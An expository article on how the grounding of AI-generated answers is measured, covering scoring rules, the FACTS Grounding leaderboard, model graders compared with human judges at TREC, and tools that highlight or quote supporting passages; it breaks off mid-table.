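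Claim-by-claim checking also takes many comparisons. An answer with 20 claims and five passages needs up to 100, and a company that wants to check every answer before a user sees it needs them done quickly. Tang, Laban and Durrett built *MiniCheck* in 2024 to address this problem. They had GPT-4 write training examples in which support for a claim depends on several sentences of a document, along with near-copies that leave out a necessary sentence. A 770-million-parameter model trained on such examples takes a document and a sentence and returns the probability that the document supports the sentence. On their tests, it was about as accurate as GPT-4 at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost. Matching GPT-4 is no longer a demanding standard, but companies still need fast, inexpensive checks, which is the reason to train a small specialized model.

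### Three scores for the same answer

Once a grader has labelled the claims, somebody still has to decide what the whole answer is worth. Take this one:

> The Carrow Head lighthouse opened in 1871 and stands 31 metres tall. It drew 50,000 visitors in 2023 and has a café. The last keeper left in 1988.

The answer makes five claims in three sentences. The sources support all of them except the café.

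| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.8 |
| Share of sentences | 2 ÷ 3 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing | One claim fails, so the answer fails | 0 |

If every sentence had a citation, TREC's weighted scale would give the second sentence half a point and the whole answer a score of 0.83 (2.5 ÷ 3). The grader's verdicts are the same in every case.

The choice of rule can also decide which system ranks first. Suppose two systems each write ten answers, and every answer makes five claims in three sentences. System A includes one invented detail in every answer, like the café. System B writes six fully supported answers and four in which only the first sentence, which contains two claims, is supported.

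| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 | 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76 | A |
| Share of sentences | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 | 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 | B |
| All-or-nothing | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | B |

Someone who forwards answers unread should prefer B, since six out of ten of its answers are fine without edits. An editor who checks every answer might prefer A, which leaves 10 details to remove instead of 12.

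All-or-nothing scoring penalizes long answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes about 90% of the time and one with 40 claims about 45% of the time. Scoring by the share of supported claims can be too lenient on long answers, because a system can dilute its mistakes with safe claims. Five more supported claims about the lighthouse would raise the score from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the unsupported claim about the café would remain.

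Also, when an answer makes only a few claims, the share that is supported can take only a few values, so answers often tie. Ispas and colleagues had this problem on a test in which a grader has to score the more faithful of two answers higher, so they reported three results, counting ties as failures, as half a point and as successes.

### The whole document in one prompt

Current language models accept tens of thousands of words at once, so an evaluator can give the grader the document, the user's request and the full response without first retrieving passages or splitting up the response. How well the model grades then depends heavily on its instructions.

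In one template by Jacovi and colleagues, the grader labels each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or needing no support. It adds a short reason and, for supported and contradictory sentences, an excerpt from the document. The grader must be very strict and use no outside knowledge unless it is trivial. In their example, a two-sentence document describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The TREC scale would give the first two the same label.

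Jacovi and colleagues compared seven templates on a few hundred responses that people had already labelled. When GPT-4o gave a single verdict on the whole response, it passed 94% of the responses that people had found inaccurate and rejected 1% of the good ones. With the sentence-by-sentence template, it passed 32% of the inaccurate responses and rejected 17% of the good ones. The model was the same both times, so saying only that "GPT-4o graded the answers" leaves out the template, which greatly affected the results.

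Long documents cause trouble for graders even with good instructions. A grader can cut the document into pieces, check the claim against each and keep the highest score, but this fails when the evidence is spread across several pieces. Suppose an answer claims that the lighthouse's architect also designed the village chapel. Page 1 of the source names the lighthouse's architect as Edith Rowan, and page 5 lists the chapel among Rowan's works. Neither page supports the claim alone, so every piece gets a low score and the grader rejects a supported claim.

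A grader that receives the whole document gets both pages but can still overlook a sentence. If it misses the evidence, it rejects a good claim, as Ines did when she skimmed page 5. If it misses a later correction ("the chapel was in fact her brother's work"), it accepts a bad one. Asking the grader for an excerpt helps with some of these errors. A program can confirm that the excerpt occurs in the document, and a person can read it in a few seconds. Neither check would reveal the correction, because the grader never quoted it.

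### FACTS Grounding

The best-known test that uses such graders is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with a public leaderboard. People wrote its prompts, each of which combines a web document, a request that calls for a long response, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine, law, technology and retail. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can calculate from its sources. They published 860 prompts and kept 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

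A document can have up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 24,000 English words. But the average is only 2,500 tokens, so at most one document in ten can reach 25,000. The scores therefore depend mostly on fairly short documents, and we can learn little from them about the buried-evidence problem.

Each response has to pass two checks. The first is whether it meets the request, because otherwise a model could avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the financial report but doesn't name any reasons. In the original version, three graders judged this, and a response failed only if all three rejected it. The rule is deliberately lenient because the test is meant to measure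 grounding, and this check is only meant to remove the worst responses. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

In the second check, a grader passes the response only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. A model's score under one grader is the share of its responses that pass both checks, and its final score is the average across graders and across the public and private prompts.

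Averaging graders' scores doesn't settle whether an individual answer is grounded when the graders disagree. If one grader notices that the café in the lighthouse answer is unsupported and another misses it, the answer fails with the first and passes with the second, so it effectively counts as half a pass in the average. This does little harm to a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a person relying on that one answer.

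The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but revised the graders' instructions. They also replaced the three original graders, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

| Model (December 2025) | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
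| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 36.2% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro came first in the wider FACTS suite, which also tests memory, web search and questions about images, but it scored five points below its predecessor on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards.

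GPT-5.2's 76% is the share of responses that passed, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a response. Far less than a quarter of what it wrote may therefore have been unsupported. If each response had 20 claims and the claims failed independently, a 76% pass rate would mean that about 98.6% of claims were supported. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes probably cluster and the rate also counts responses that failed for not meeting the request.

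Scores from the two versions aren't comparable either. The best model in the original results scored 83.6%, higher than any model scored a year later on the same prompts. No model appears in both sets of results, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from stricter grading and how much from the models. Every answer is graded by the same rubric only as long as nobody changes the grader, and developers keep retiring old models.

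### Panels of graders

FACTS uses more than one grader because models tend to favour their own writing. In the original test, Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. One plausible reason is that a model accepts the same inferences when it grades as when it writes.

The final scores on the public prompts give an idea of how much one grader can matter:

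| Model that answered | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 86.4% | 77.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.1% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.4% | 73.8% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 71.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 70.7% | 78.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when it graded itself, third when Gemini 1.5 Pro graded it and fourth when GPT-4o did. But its lead in its own grading was within the margin of error, and it ranked itself third on the private prompts. GPT-4o ranked itself last among these five models. The graders differed more in strictness than in ranking, and GPT-4o scored identical responses about 9 to 16 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. A uniformly strict grader lowers every score without changing the ranking, so the choice of grader affects the ranking less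 than the scores.

With one grader from each of three companies, every company had one grader that might favour it, and the advantages roughly cancelled out. The current pair has no grader from Anthropic. If the old preference extended to whole model families, having one of the two graders would raise Google's and OpenAI's scores by about a point and a half. That wouldn't explain why Claude 4.5 Opus trailed GPT-5 by 7.5 points, but it could easily change the order of models with close scores.

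Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article for journalists, raises the related worry that Google designed the test, supplied one of the two graders, and has models in the competition. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests and keeps the private prompts, but Google also owns Kaggle. An outsider can at least repeat the public half of the test with other graders, but cannot repeat an evaluation that relied on an annotation team that has since disbanded.

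Panels cost more and may not always be necessary. For the part of the FACTS suite that tests memory, Cheng and colleagues compared a mixed panel of three models with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The rankings were the same, so they kept the single grader. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a similar check on 615 business questions. Small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each regraded the answers of three models from the same companies, and the choice of grader did not significantly affect how the three compared.

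Both results come from easier grading tasks, though. In the memory test, the grader compares a short answer with a known correct one. In the business test, it uses a checklist and a reference solution. A grader checking for support has no answer key and must decide whether anything in a long document backs a claim, which leaves more room for a model's habits to affect the verdict. The business comparison also relied on correlations, which stay high even if one grader consistently scores ten points lower than another.

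A panel of models, like a panel of human judges, corrects only the errors that its members don't all share. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both miss the same sentence on page 5, or both accept "because" where the source has only "and then", the average of their verdicts is as wrong as either one. Large language models are trained on much the same web text, so there is no reason to expect their errors to be independent, and a grader from a third company might share them.

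## The case for people checking passages that a machine selected

A person who sees a claim beside its source sentence can notice in a few seconds that the claim has "because" where the source has only "and then". Most of the person's time goes to searching a long document for the right sentence. Some researchers therefore want a machine to find the passages and a person to judge whether they support the claim.

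The argument is strongest where searching for a passage differs most from judging it. Searching takes longer as the document grows, and a person can get bored partway through, which isn't a problem for a program. Comparing one marked sentence with one claim takes about the same effort whether the document has two pages or sixty, and it requires the ordinary reader's understanding that the definition of support relies on. A machine could have made the mark that led Ines to the sentence about the last keeper. A bad highlight should also do less harm than a bad verdict, because the person reads the marked sentence and can reject it.

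All of this assumes that finding the lines takes most of a checker's time and deciding what they mean takes little. The AIS annotators' complaints about reading make that plausible, but they are not a timing of the two steps. What researchers have measured is the amount of text. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, used a collection of news summaries in which people had marked the source text behind each statement. They counted how many characters a reader would have to get through at different levels of detail:

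| Source text shown to the reader | To check one fact | To check a whole sentence of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Entire documents | 4,680 characters | 7,227 characters |
| Supporting sentences | 279 characters | 485 characters |
| Supporting spans | 128 characters | 231 characters |

A span is a run of consecutive words, which may be shorter than a sentence. At 200 words a minute, 4,680 characters take about four minutes to read and 128 take about six seconds. This saving comes from spans that people marked, so a machine has to choose spans equally well to save as much time.

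### From a document to a span

When an answer cites a whole document, the reader has to search it for the supporting passage. To narrow the search, a system can have a language model identify the sentences or spans that support the answer, either while the model writes the answer or afterwards. The system can also narrow the part of the answer being checked, since a reader may doubt only one fact in a sentence. Generated sentences contained 2.6 facts on average in tests by Hirsch and colleagues.

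In LAQuer (Localized Attribution Queries), the reader first selects the doubtful words in the answer. A language model then rewrites the selection so that it makes sense alone. In one example, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. The model copies out the source spans that support the rewritten statement, and a program searches for them in the source, allowing small differences. If the program can't find them, it repeats the request up to five times. If that fails, it uses the answer's existing citation or all the source documents.

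For long answers to questions, showing only the highlights cut the text to read from about 4,640 content words (leaving out words such as "the" and "of") to 38. Hirsch and colleagues also judged a small sample by hand, with 20 examples per condition. The full documents supported about 91% of the facts, but the highlights alone supported only 59.5%. For summaries of several news articles, support fell from 91.5% to 39%. Often the highlights lacked the broader subject. In a summary of Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings, the model highlighted the "issues" discussed but left out the words showing that they concerned the Supreme Court. A strict checker would reject such a fact, while a lenient one would supply the missing subject from memory and accept it.

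Prompting a large model for every query is also expensive. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, who also tried their highlights on 12 people, trained a model with only a billion parameters to do the job. Their method, SynQA, produces the training data backwards. Instead of giving a model a question and asking it to find the evidence, they pick the evidence first:

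1. A program selects sentences from a Wikipedia article, or follows links to connect sentences from up to three articles.
2. A larger model sees only these sentences and writes a question and answer that depend on them.
3. The program adds up to three similar articles that don't contain the answer, so that the small model must learn to ignore them.

This gives about a million examples in which the supporting sentences are known in advance. But the larger model can still draw a conclusion that the sentences don't support. In the paper's example, the sentences establish that Michael Jordan won six championships with the Chicago Bulls and that the Bulls play at the United Center. The generated question is which arena he won them in, and the answer is the United Center. The sentences don't establish where he won them, and the arena opened in 1994, after the first three titles.

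The small model nevertheless did well on SQuAD, where most questions need only one sentence of evidence. About 96% of the sentences it marked were needed (precision), and it marked about 96% of the needed sentences (recall). On HotpotQA, where answers combine several sentences, precision was 89.6% and recall was 69.4%, so the marks were mostly relevant but about three in ten needed sentences were unmarked. A 70-billion-parameter model without the special training had similar precision but only 37.5% recall. Low recall is harder for a checker to correct, because irrelevant highlights can be dismissed but nothing shows which needed sentences were missed.

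Other small models only score text. *Provence* (2025) introduced a model that removes irrelevant sentences from a retrieved passage before the passage reaches the answering model, and the same scores can be used to choose highlights. *XProvence* (2026), a multilingual version, describes the selection rule. The model processes the question and passage together and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Tokens that score above a threshold count as relevant, and a sentence stays if more than half of its tokens are relevant, so a 20-token sentence needs at least 11. Such a model can't invent text, because it only labels words that are already there. But it scores relevance to a question, and a sentence that contradicts the answer may be as relevant as one that supports it.

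### Quotations that a program can check

A system can also require the answering model to copy a supporting quotation for every claim. An ordinary program can then search the source for the exact text to check that the quotation exists, without relying on a model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines. Their program accepted exact copies, copies that differed only in details such as capital letters or symbols, and copies with an ellipsis in the middle. A model grader then decided whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim. For claims with only partial support, the grader also looked for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the answering model had read.

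| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims their quotations fully support | Claims supported after searching the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. For example, it claimed that low-dose aspirin was recommended from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. Added details like this caused most of the failures in every model. Less often, the models strengthened a recommendation, widened the group of patients or presented an association as a cause. The evidence for most of the claims was in the sections the models had read,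 so the larger models' main weakness was quoting too little text. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models to quote support for every point, most improved, but a gap between accurate quotation and full support remained.

### Do machines mark what people would mark?

The F1 score is the usual measure of overlap between two highlights. It is twice the number of words they share, divided by the sum of their word counts. Suppose Tom marks all 12 words of "The last keeper left in March 1988, and nobody has replaced him", and Ines marks only "left in March 1988". They share four words, so F1 is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5, which looks like half-agreement even though both chose the same sentence.

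People don't score much better than that in practice. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) collected 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a relevant text. For each claim, two annotators marked the smallest part of the text that supported it, and the F1 between them was 48 out of 100. Matching words in the claim to words in the text scored below 18, so the annotators' agreement was based on more than shared vocabulary.

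The best models scored 55 and 56 against one of the two sets of human marks, higher than the people scored against each other, but this doesn't show that models are better than people at finding evidence. The two sets came from different annotation tools, and every model matched the same set better, which suggests that the tools encouraged different marking habits. Jarolím and colleagues also had to leave out every response in which a model failed to copy the text exactly, and those may have been the harder cases.

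Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, examined whether such disagreements are mistakes. Models and people marked errors in generated text and translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles, so the study bears only indirectly on supporting passages. The researchers judged 49.5% of a sample of model marks correct, and 45.3% of a sample of marks by screened crowdworkers. The samples aren't quite comparable, since only the model sample included the propaganda task. The correct model marks overlapped with human marks by only 24%, or 51% ignoring error categories, so a machine's mark can evidently be right where no person marked anything.

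Neither study shows how a highlighter behaves when a passage contains nothing useful, which is very common in retrieval. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *ACL-Verbatim*. They wrote a program that turns sections of computational linguistics papers into search queries, took 20 queries, and retrieved five passages for each. They read the 100 query-passage pairs themselves, found relevant text in 47 passages, and marked 78 reference spans. In one passage they marked 92 of about 4,700 characters, and in another three-quarters of the text.

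A small token classifier with 150 million parameters got the highest F1, 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model, GLM-5. Its advantage came from marking less text. It left 60 of the 100 passages unmarked, while one version of Mistral Small, with instructions that favoured longer extracts, left only 35 unmarked. Since 53 passages had no relevant text, that version of Mistral must have marked at least 18 of them wrongly. That version also found 73% of the words in the reference text, compared with the classifier's 45%. Recski and colleagues did not measure how well people agree on this task, so nobody knows what F1 a careful human would get.

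People seem to agree far more about what a fixed quotation supports than about which words to mark. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two authors independently labelled 70 claims alongside their quotations, and their kappa was 0.853. Kappa and F1 aren't comparable, and co-authors share an understanding of the labels. Still, the contrast suits a division of work in which the machine picks the words and a person judges whether they support the claim. It also makes overlap with human marks a poor target for a highlighter. Whether the marked text is enough to settle the claim matters more, and LAQuer's short spans and Claude Opus 5's quotations fell short on that measure.

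### When the next sentence changes the meaning

Suppose an answer claims that "Dogs travel free on the Carrow Head ferry" and cites the operator's eight-page brochure. Page 2 reads:

> Dogs travel free on all crossings. From June to September, this applies only to assistance dogs.

The machine highlights the first sentence. Ines, who is checking the answer, sees that the claim nearly matches its wording and marks the claim as fully supported. She judged correctly given what she was shown, but a family with a spaniel will still have to pay in July.

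The prompt in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of misleading scientific citations, calls this kind of error over-generalization, meaning that the citing text broadens a specific finding in the source. A reader can detect the error from the whole paragraph but not from the highlight, because the machine has removed the limit on the finding along with the irrelevant text.

The obvious reply is to show more of the source. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give rules for highlights that are short but complete. In one example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the date refers only to "the reef", so they also mark the nearest earlier clause that names it, and they leave out a remark about pollution. Half of their 800 hand-marked examples needed more than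 one segment, but they chose that proportion, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Their rule for a missing subject adds earlier text. In the ferry example, the limit comes afterwards, and only the broader requirement that a highlight be sufficient would include it.

Models also tend to cite better in paragraph-sized chunks than in single sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four models the same documents, divided into numbered chunks of between 1 and 32 sentences, and compared citations that covered similar amounts of text. The citations were usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Compared with single-sentence chunks, the best chunk size improved citation quality by a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting a text into single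 sentences separates statements from the context they depend on.

A paragraph takes longer to read than a span, but a display can mark the key words strongly and keep the sentences around them in view. Ines would then have the rule about assistance dogs directly below the highlight. She might not read it, though, because she would take the coloured words to be the important part.

### Contrary evidence on another page

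Surrounding sentences don't help if the limit is far from the selected passage. Suppose page 2 has only the first sentence, and a notice on page 7 reads "From 1 March, every dog needs a £3 ticket." A machine that has to find support for the claim will find it on page 2 and stop, and nothing on Ines's screen will show that the brochure also contains evidence against the claim.

The remedy is a second search with the opposite goal. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built one into a procedure they call a Tribunal. One model, the Advocate, proposes quotations that support or refute the claim. Another, the Challenger, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications without access to the Advocate's reply. A program checks that every quotation exists. A third model, the Auditor, then decides what each quotation establishes,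 without being told which model proposed it or which side it was meant to help. A quotation counts only if the Auditor's reading agrees with the one proposed.

On 300 real claims with prepared evidence, the Tribunal reached no verdict on almost half. When it did reach one, it was right about 77% to 81% of the time. So searching for both sides doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, and models filled every role in these tests. But a person could take the Auditor's place, and the blind reading would suit a person as well as a model. If the screen showed both ferry sentences without labelling either as "support", Ines would have twice as much to read and would have to work out for herself how the sentences fit together.

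### Quotations that don't exist

A model may also produce a quotation that isn't in the source, such as "Dogs of any size travel free all year." The quotation answers the question, and a checker who sees nothing else has no reason to doubt it.

Copying errors range from harmless to serious, and their frequency depends heavily on the task. In the clinical test, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed the string match. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study with ten test transcripts, the same model copied parents' words exactly in only 46.9% of cases. Ignoring punctuation raised that to 59.4%, so the strict match had rejected some quotations only because of punctuation. In the Czech and Slovak study, the worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, failed to copy correctly in 61.8% of the samples.

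Developers can loosen the match, but the system may then accept invented text. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether research papers are original, aligns the words of a quotation with the document and accepts the quotation if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. A rule like that could accept "Dogs travel free on all crossings all year", since six of its eight words match the brochure in order. *OpenNovelty* sensibly flags quotations that don't match, and automatically withdraws a finding that a paper is unoriginal if no verified quotation supports it.

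A safer design never asks the model to copy text. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which looks for exaggeration in scientific papers, numbers the sentences and has models reply with the numbers, so that an ordinary program can fetch the original text. Token classifiers avoid invented text in a similar way. Words taken from the source can still misrepresent it. If the matching rule permits an ellipsis and ignores capital letters, "Dogs travel free … from June to September" could pass because every word comes from the brochure, even though the quotation reverses the brochure's meaning. The checker should therefore see a quotation in its place on the page, not on a separate card.

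### A highlight where nothing supports the claim

Finally, suppose the answer claims that the ferry runs on Christmas Day, but the brochure never mentions Christmas. A highlighter that always returns its best match might mark "The ferry runs seven days a week." That sentence is in the brochure and on the right subject, so Ines may well read it as covering Christmas. Without the highlight, she might have searched for "Christmas", found nothing, and rejected the claim.

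Models also mistake related passages for supporting ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations by swapping the cited page for another page of the same case. The new page usually concerned the same dispute, and models often accepted it for that reason without checking for the exact proposition. GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% of the swaps, or 59.8% when it reasoned before answering. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave their systems only passages written for other claims, the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps partly from memory.

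Designers can respond by letting the highlighter return nothing and displaying a message that it found no supporting passage. The small classifier in *ACL-Verbatim* suggests that training on irrelevant passages helps. But a highlighter that leaves more passages blank also misses more evidence. That classifier marked 40 passages although 47 had relevant text, so it must have missed all the relevant text in at least seven. On the screen, those passages would look the same as ones correctly left blank.

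When the machine highlights nothing for a fact, the checker therefore has to read the whole document. Highlighting can still save most of the reading. Suppose the machine finds nothing for one fact in ten. With the character counts from the news summaries, the checker reads an average of 0.9 × 128 + 0.1 × 4,680, or about 583 characters per fact, an eighth of what they would read without highlights. But 80% of that reading comes from the facts with no highlights, so a checker in a hurry would save the most time by assuming those facts are unsupported.

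## How closely model graders agree with careful human readers

In a large comparison at TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues had people and GPT-4o judge the same sentences against the same passages. The sentences came from 45 submissions' answers to 36 questions taken from recent Bing searches. For 22 of the questions, NIST-trained judges made 6,742 judgments, seeing only a sentence and the first passage it cited. For the other 14, they made 4,165 judgments in which they could also see GPT-4o's verdict and either keep or change it.

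The human judge and the model grader gave the same verdict (full, partial or no support) on 56% of the pairs the human judged from scratch and on 72% of the pairs where the human could see the model's verdict. Their rankings of the submissions agreed much more closely, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

Given how often the model and the human judges used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement on the judgments made from scratch, so the observed 56% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. That is low, but it's hard to say how low, because Thakur and colleagues don't report how often two NIST judges agreed on the same pairs. Two human judges may also have disagreed on some of the 44% where the model and the human differed.

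The published totals are enough to work out how the verdicts combined when people judged from scratch:

| Human judge | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| No support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judge. It gave the higher verdict on 31% of the pairs and the lower one on 13%. When the human judge found no support, GPT-4o agreed only about four times in ten and found full support about one time in six. Those two figures matter more than the overall agreement rate of 56% when a grader is meant to catch unsupported sentences.

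### The trouble with partial support

In more than four-fifths of the disagreements, one side chose partial support and the other did not. One side chose full support and the other chose no support in only 7.4% of all pairs. If the scale had offered only two options, full support or less than full support, agreement would have been 74% and kappa about 0.47.

Earlier automatic methods, even the best ones, also struggled to recognise partial support. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested similarity measures, entailment classifiers and GPT-3.5 on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from the 2023 audit of search engines. Most of these tools returned a single score and couldn't choose among full, partial and no support, so the researchers tested how well each tool separated each pair of labels. No tool was best at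 everything. One cited page confirms that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but doesn't place it off the coast of Tasmania, as the statement does. Three of the tools gave that pair noticeably inconsistent scores.

Partial support is hard to judge partly because no one has defined where it begins. Suppose an answer claims that "The Carrow Head lighthouse closes in winter" and cites a passage that gives only the building's height. A very literal reader could call this partial support, since the passage confirms that Carrow Head has a lighthouse. Most people would call it no support, because the claim is about closing. At TREC, GPT-4o's labels were closer to the literal reading. It chose partial support for 36% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the human judges. The wording of the scale doesn't explain the difference, because the judges' version reserved "no support" for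 completely irrelevant passages, which should have made them use that label less often.

### A second reading of 537 disagreements

When a human judge and a model grader disagree, either could be wrong. So Thakur and colleagues randomly selected about 15 disagreements per question, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| The independent reader matched | Original judgment from scratch | Original judgment with GPT-4o's verdict on view |
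|---|---|---|
| The original human judge | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| GPT-4o | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that a model may be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result is evidence against treating any single annotator's verdict as the truth, but it depends on one extra reader. That reader chose full support for half of the pairs, while the original judges most often chose no support and GPT-4o most often chose partial support. The reader may simply have been more lenient than both, which would lead them to agree more often with whichever was less strict.

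The sample also contains only disagreements, so the low kappas in the table don't measure how well people agree in general, and the sample leaves out cases in which judge and grader made the same mistake. If the independent reader had agreed with every verdict the two shared, GPT-4o would have been right on about 78% of the pairs judged from scratch (56% plus half of the remaining 44%), and the human judge on about 70%. Both figures would be lower if some of the shared verdicts were wrong. The re-reading therefore gives GPT-4o a modest lead over one NIST judge, but the independent reader would still disagree with it on at least a fifth of the pairs.

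A second model, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, judged the same disagreements with the same prompt. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the pairs judged from scratch, and its kappa with the original judges was −0.20. The two models, though from different companies, evidently shared some tendencies, such as favoring partial support. Adding Llama to a panel with GPT-4o would have made the panel's verdicts look more certain without making them much more accurate.

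### What people and GPT-4o get wrong

The human errors came mostly from careless reading. One answer described Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and also calls the romance age-appropriate, but the human judge found no support. Thakur and colleagues noticed that human judges tended to miss statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, which is surprising for passages of only ten sentences.

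Human judges also sometimes marked unsupported sentences as supported. One sentence stated that Taylor Swift dated Harry Styles soon after her breakup with Conor Kennedy, and cited the general introduction to a list of her boyfriends. The human judge marked it as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked it as unsupported. Thakur and colleagues agree with GPT-4o and suspect that judges in such cases relied on what they already knew about the topic.

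GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It sometimes ignored the end of a long sentence and so rated the sentence as fully supported too easily. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared a theme with the sentence but backed none of its content. It could also be too strict. For a sentence about Swift dating the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner when she was 20, it found only partial support in a passage that gives both ages and suggests the relationship may have been illegal.

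A second human reader would probably catch many of the human judges' mistakes. GPT-4o's mistakes look more systematic, the kind that a second run of the same model would repeat. A better prompt might help. Thakur and colleagues told GPT-4o to return only a label, so it could not check a sentence piece by piece in its response, as many newer graders do.

### Judging with the machine's verdict on view

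Agreement rose from 56% to 72% when the judges were shown the verdict, probably partly because seeing it changed what they wrote. The two figures come from different questions, so the second set could have been easier, but GPT-4o's own labels suggest that it wasn't much easier. Full, partial and no support made up 46%, 36% and 18% of its verdicts in the first set and 49%, 32% and 19% in the second.

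The change was mostly in mild disagreements. Pairs that the judge labeled "no support" and GPT-4o labeled "partial support" fell from 15.1% to about 8.5% of the total. Pairs that the judge labeled "no support" and GPT-4o labeled "full support" rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%. The judges seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label when the case was close and overruled it when they thought it was plainly wrong.

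Judges who saw GPT-4o's verdict may have had good reason to accept it. Seeing "partial support" might have led them to look again and find a line they had missed. But they might also have accepted the verdict just because it was there, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. The re-reading of 537 pairs can't separate these explanations, because it left out every pair on which the judge had accepted GPT-4o's verdict. Doing so would take an experiment that shows the verdict to some judges and hides it from others on the same pairs.

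### A different grader in 2025

TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with longer questions and a new grader, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. NIST's judges and the model both assessed support in answers to 17 of the questions. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the two ranked the submissions similarly, with more scatter on individual questions, and they call the model a reliable surrogate for judging whole systems. (The same overview reports that automatic and human labels matched at most 34% of the time in another task. That task was about whether passages are relevant to a question, on a five-level scale, and has no bearing on support.)

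GPT-OSS 120B was also more generous than the judges. It scored nearly every submission higher, by 13 or 14 points on average, but the difference varied a lot from one submission to the next:

| Submission | Weighted precision, human judges | Weighted precision, GPT-OSS 120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
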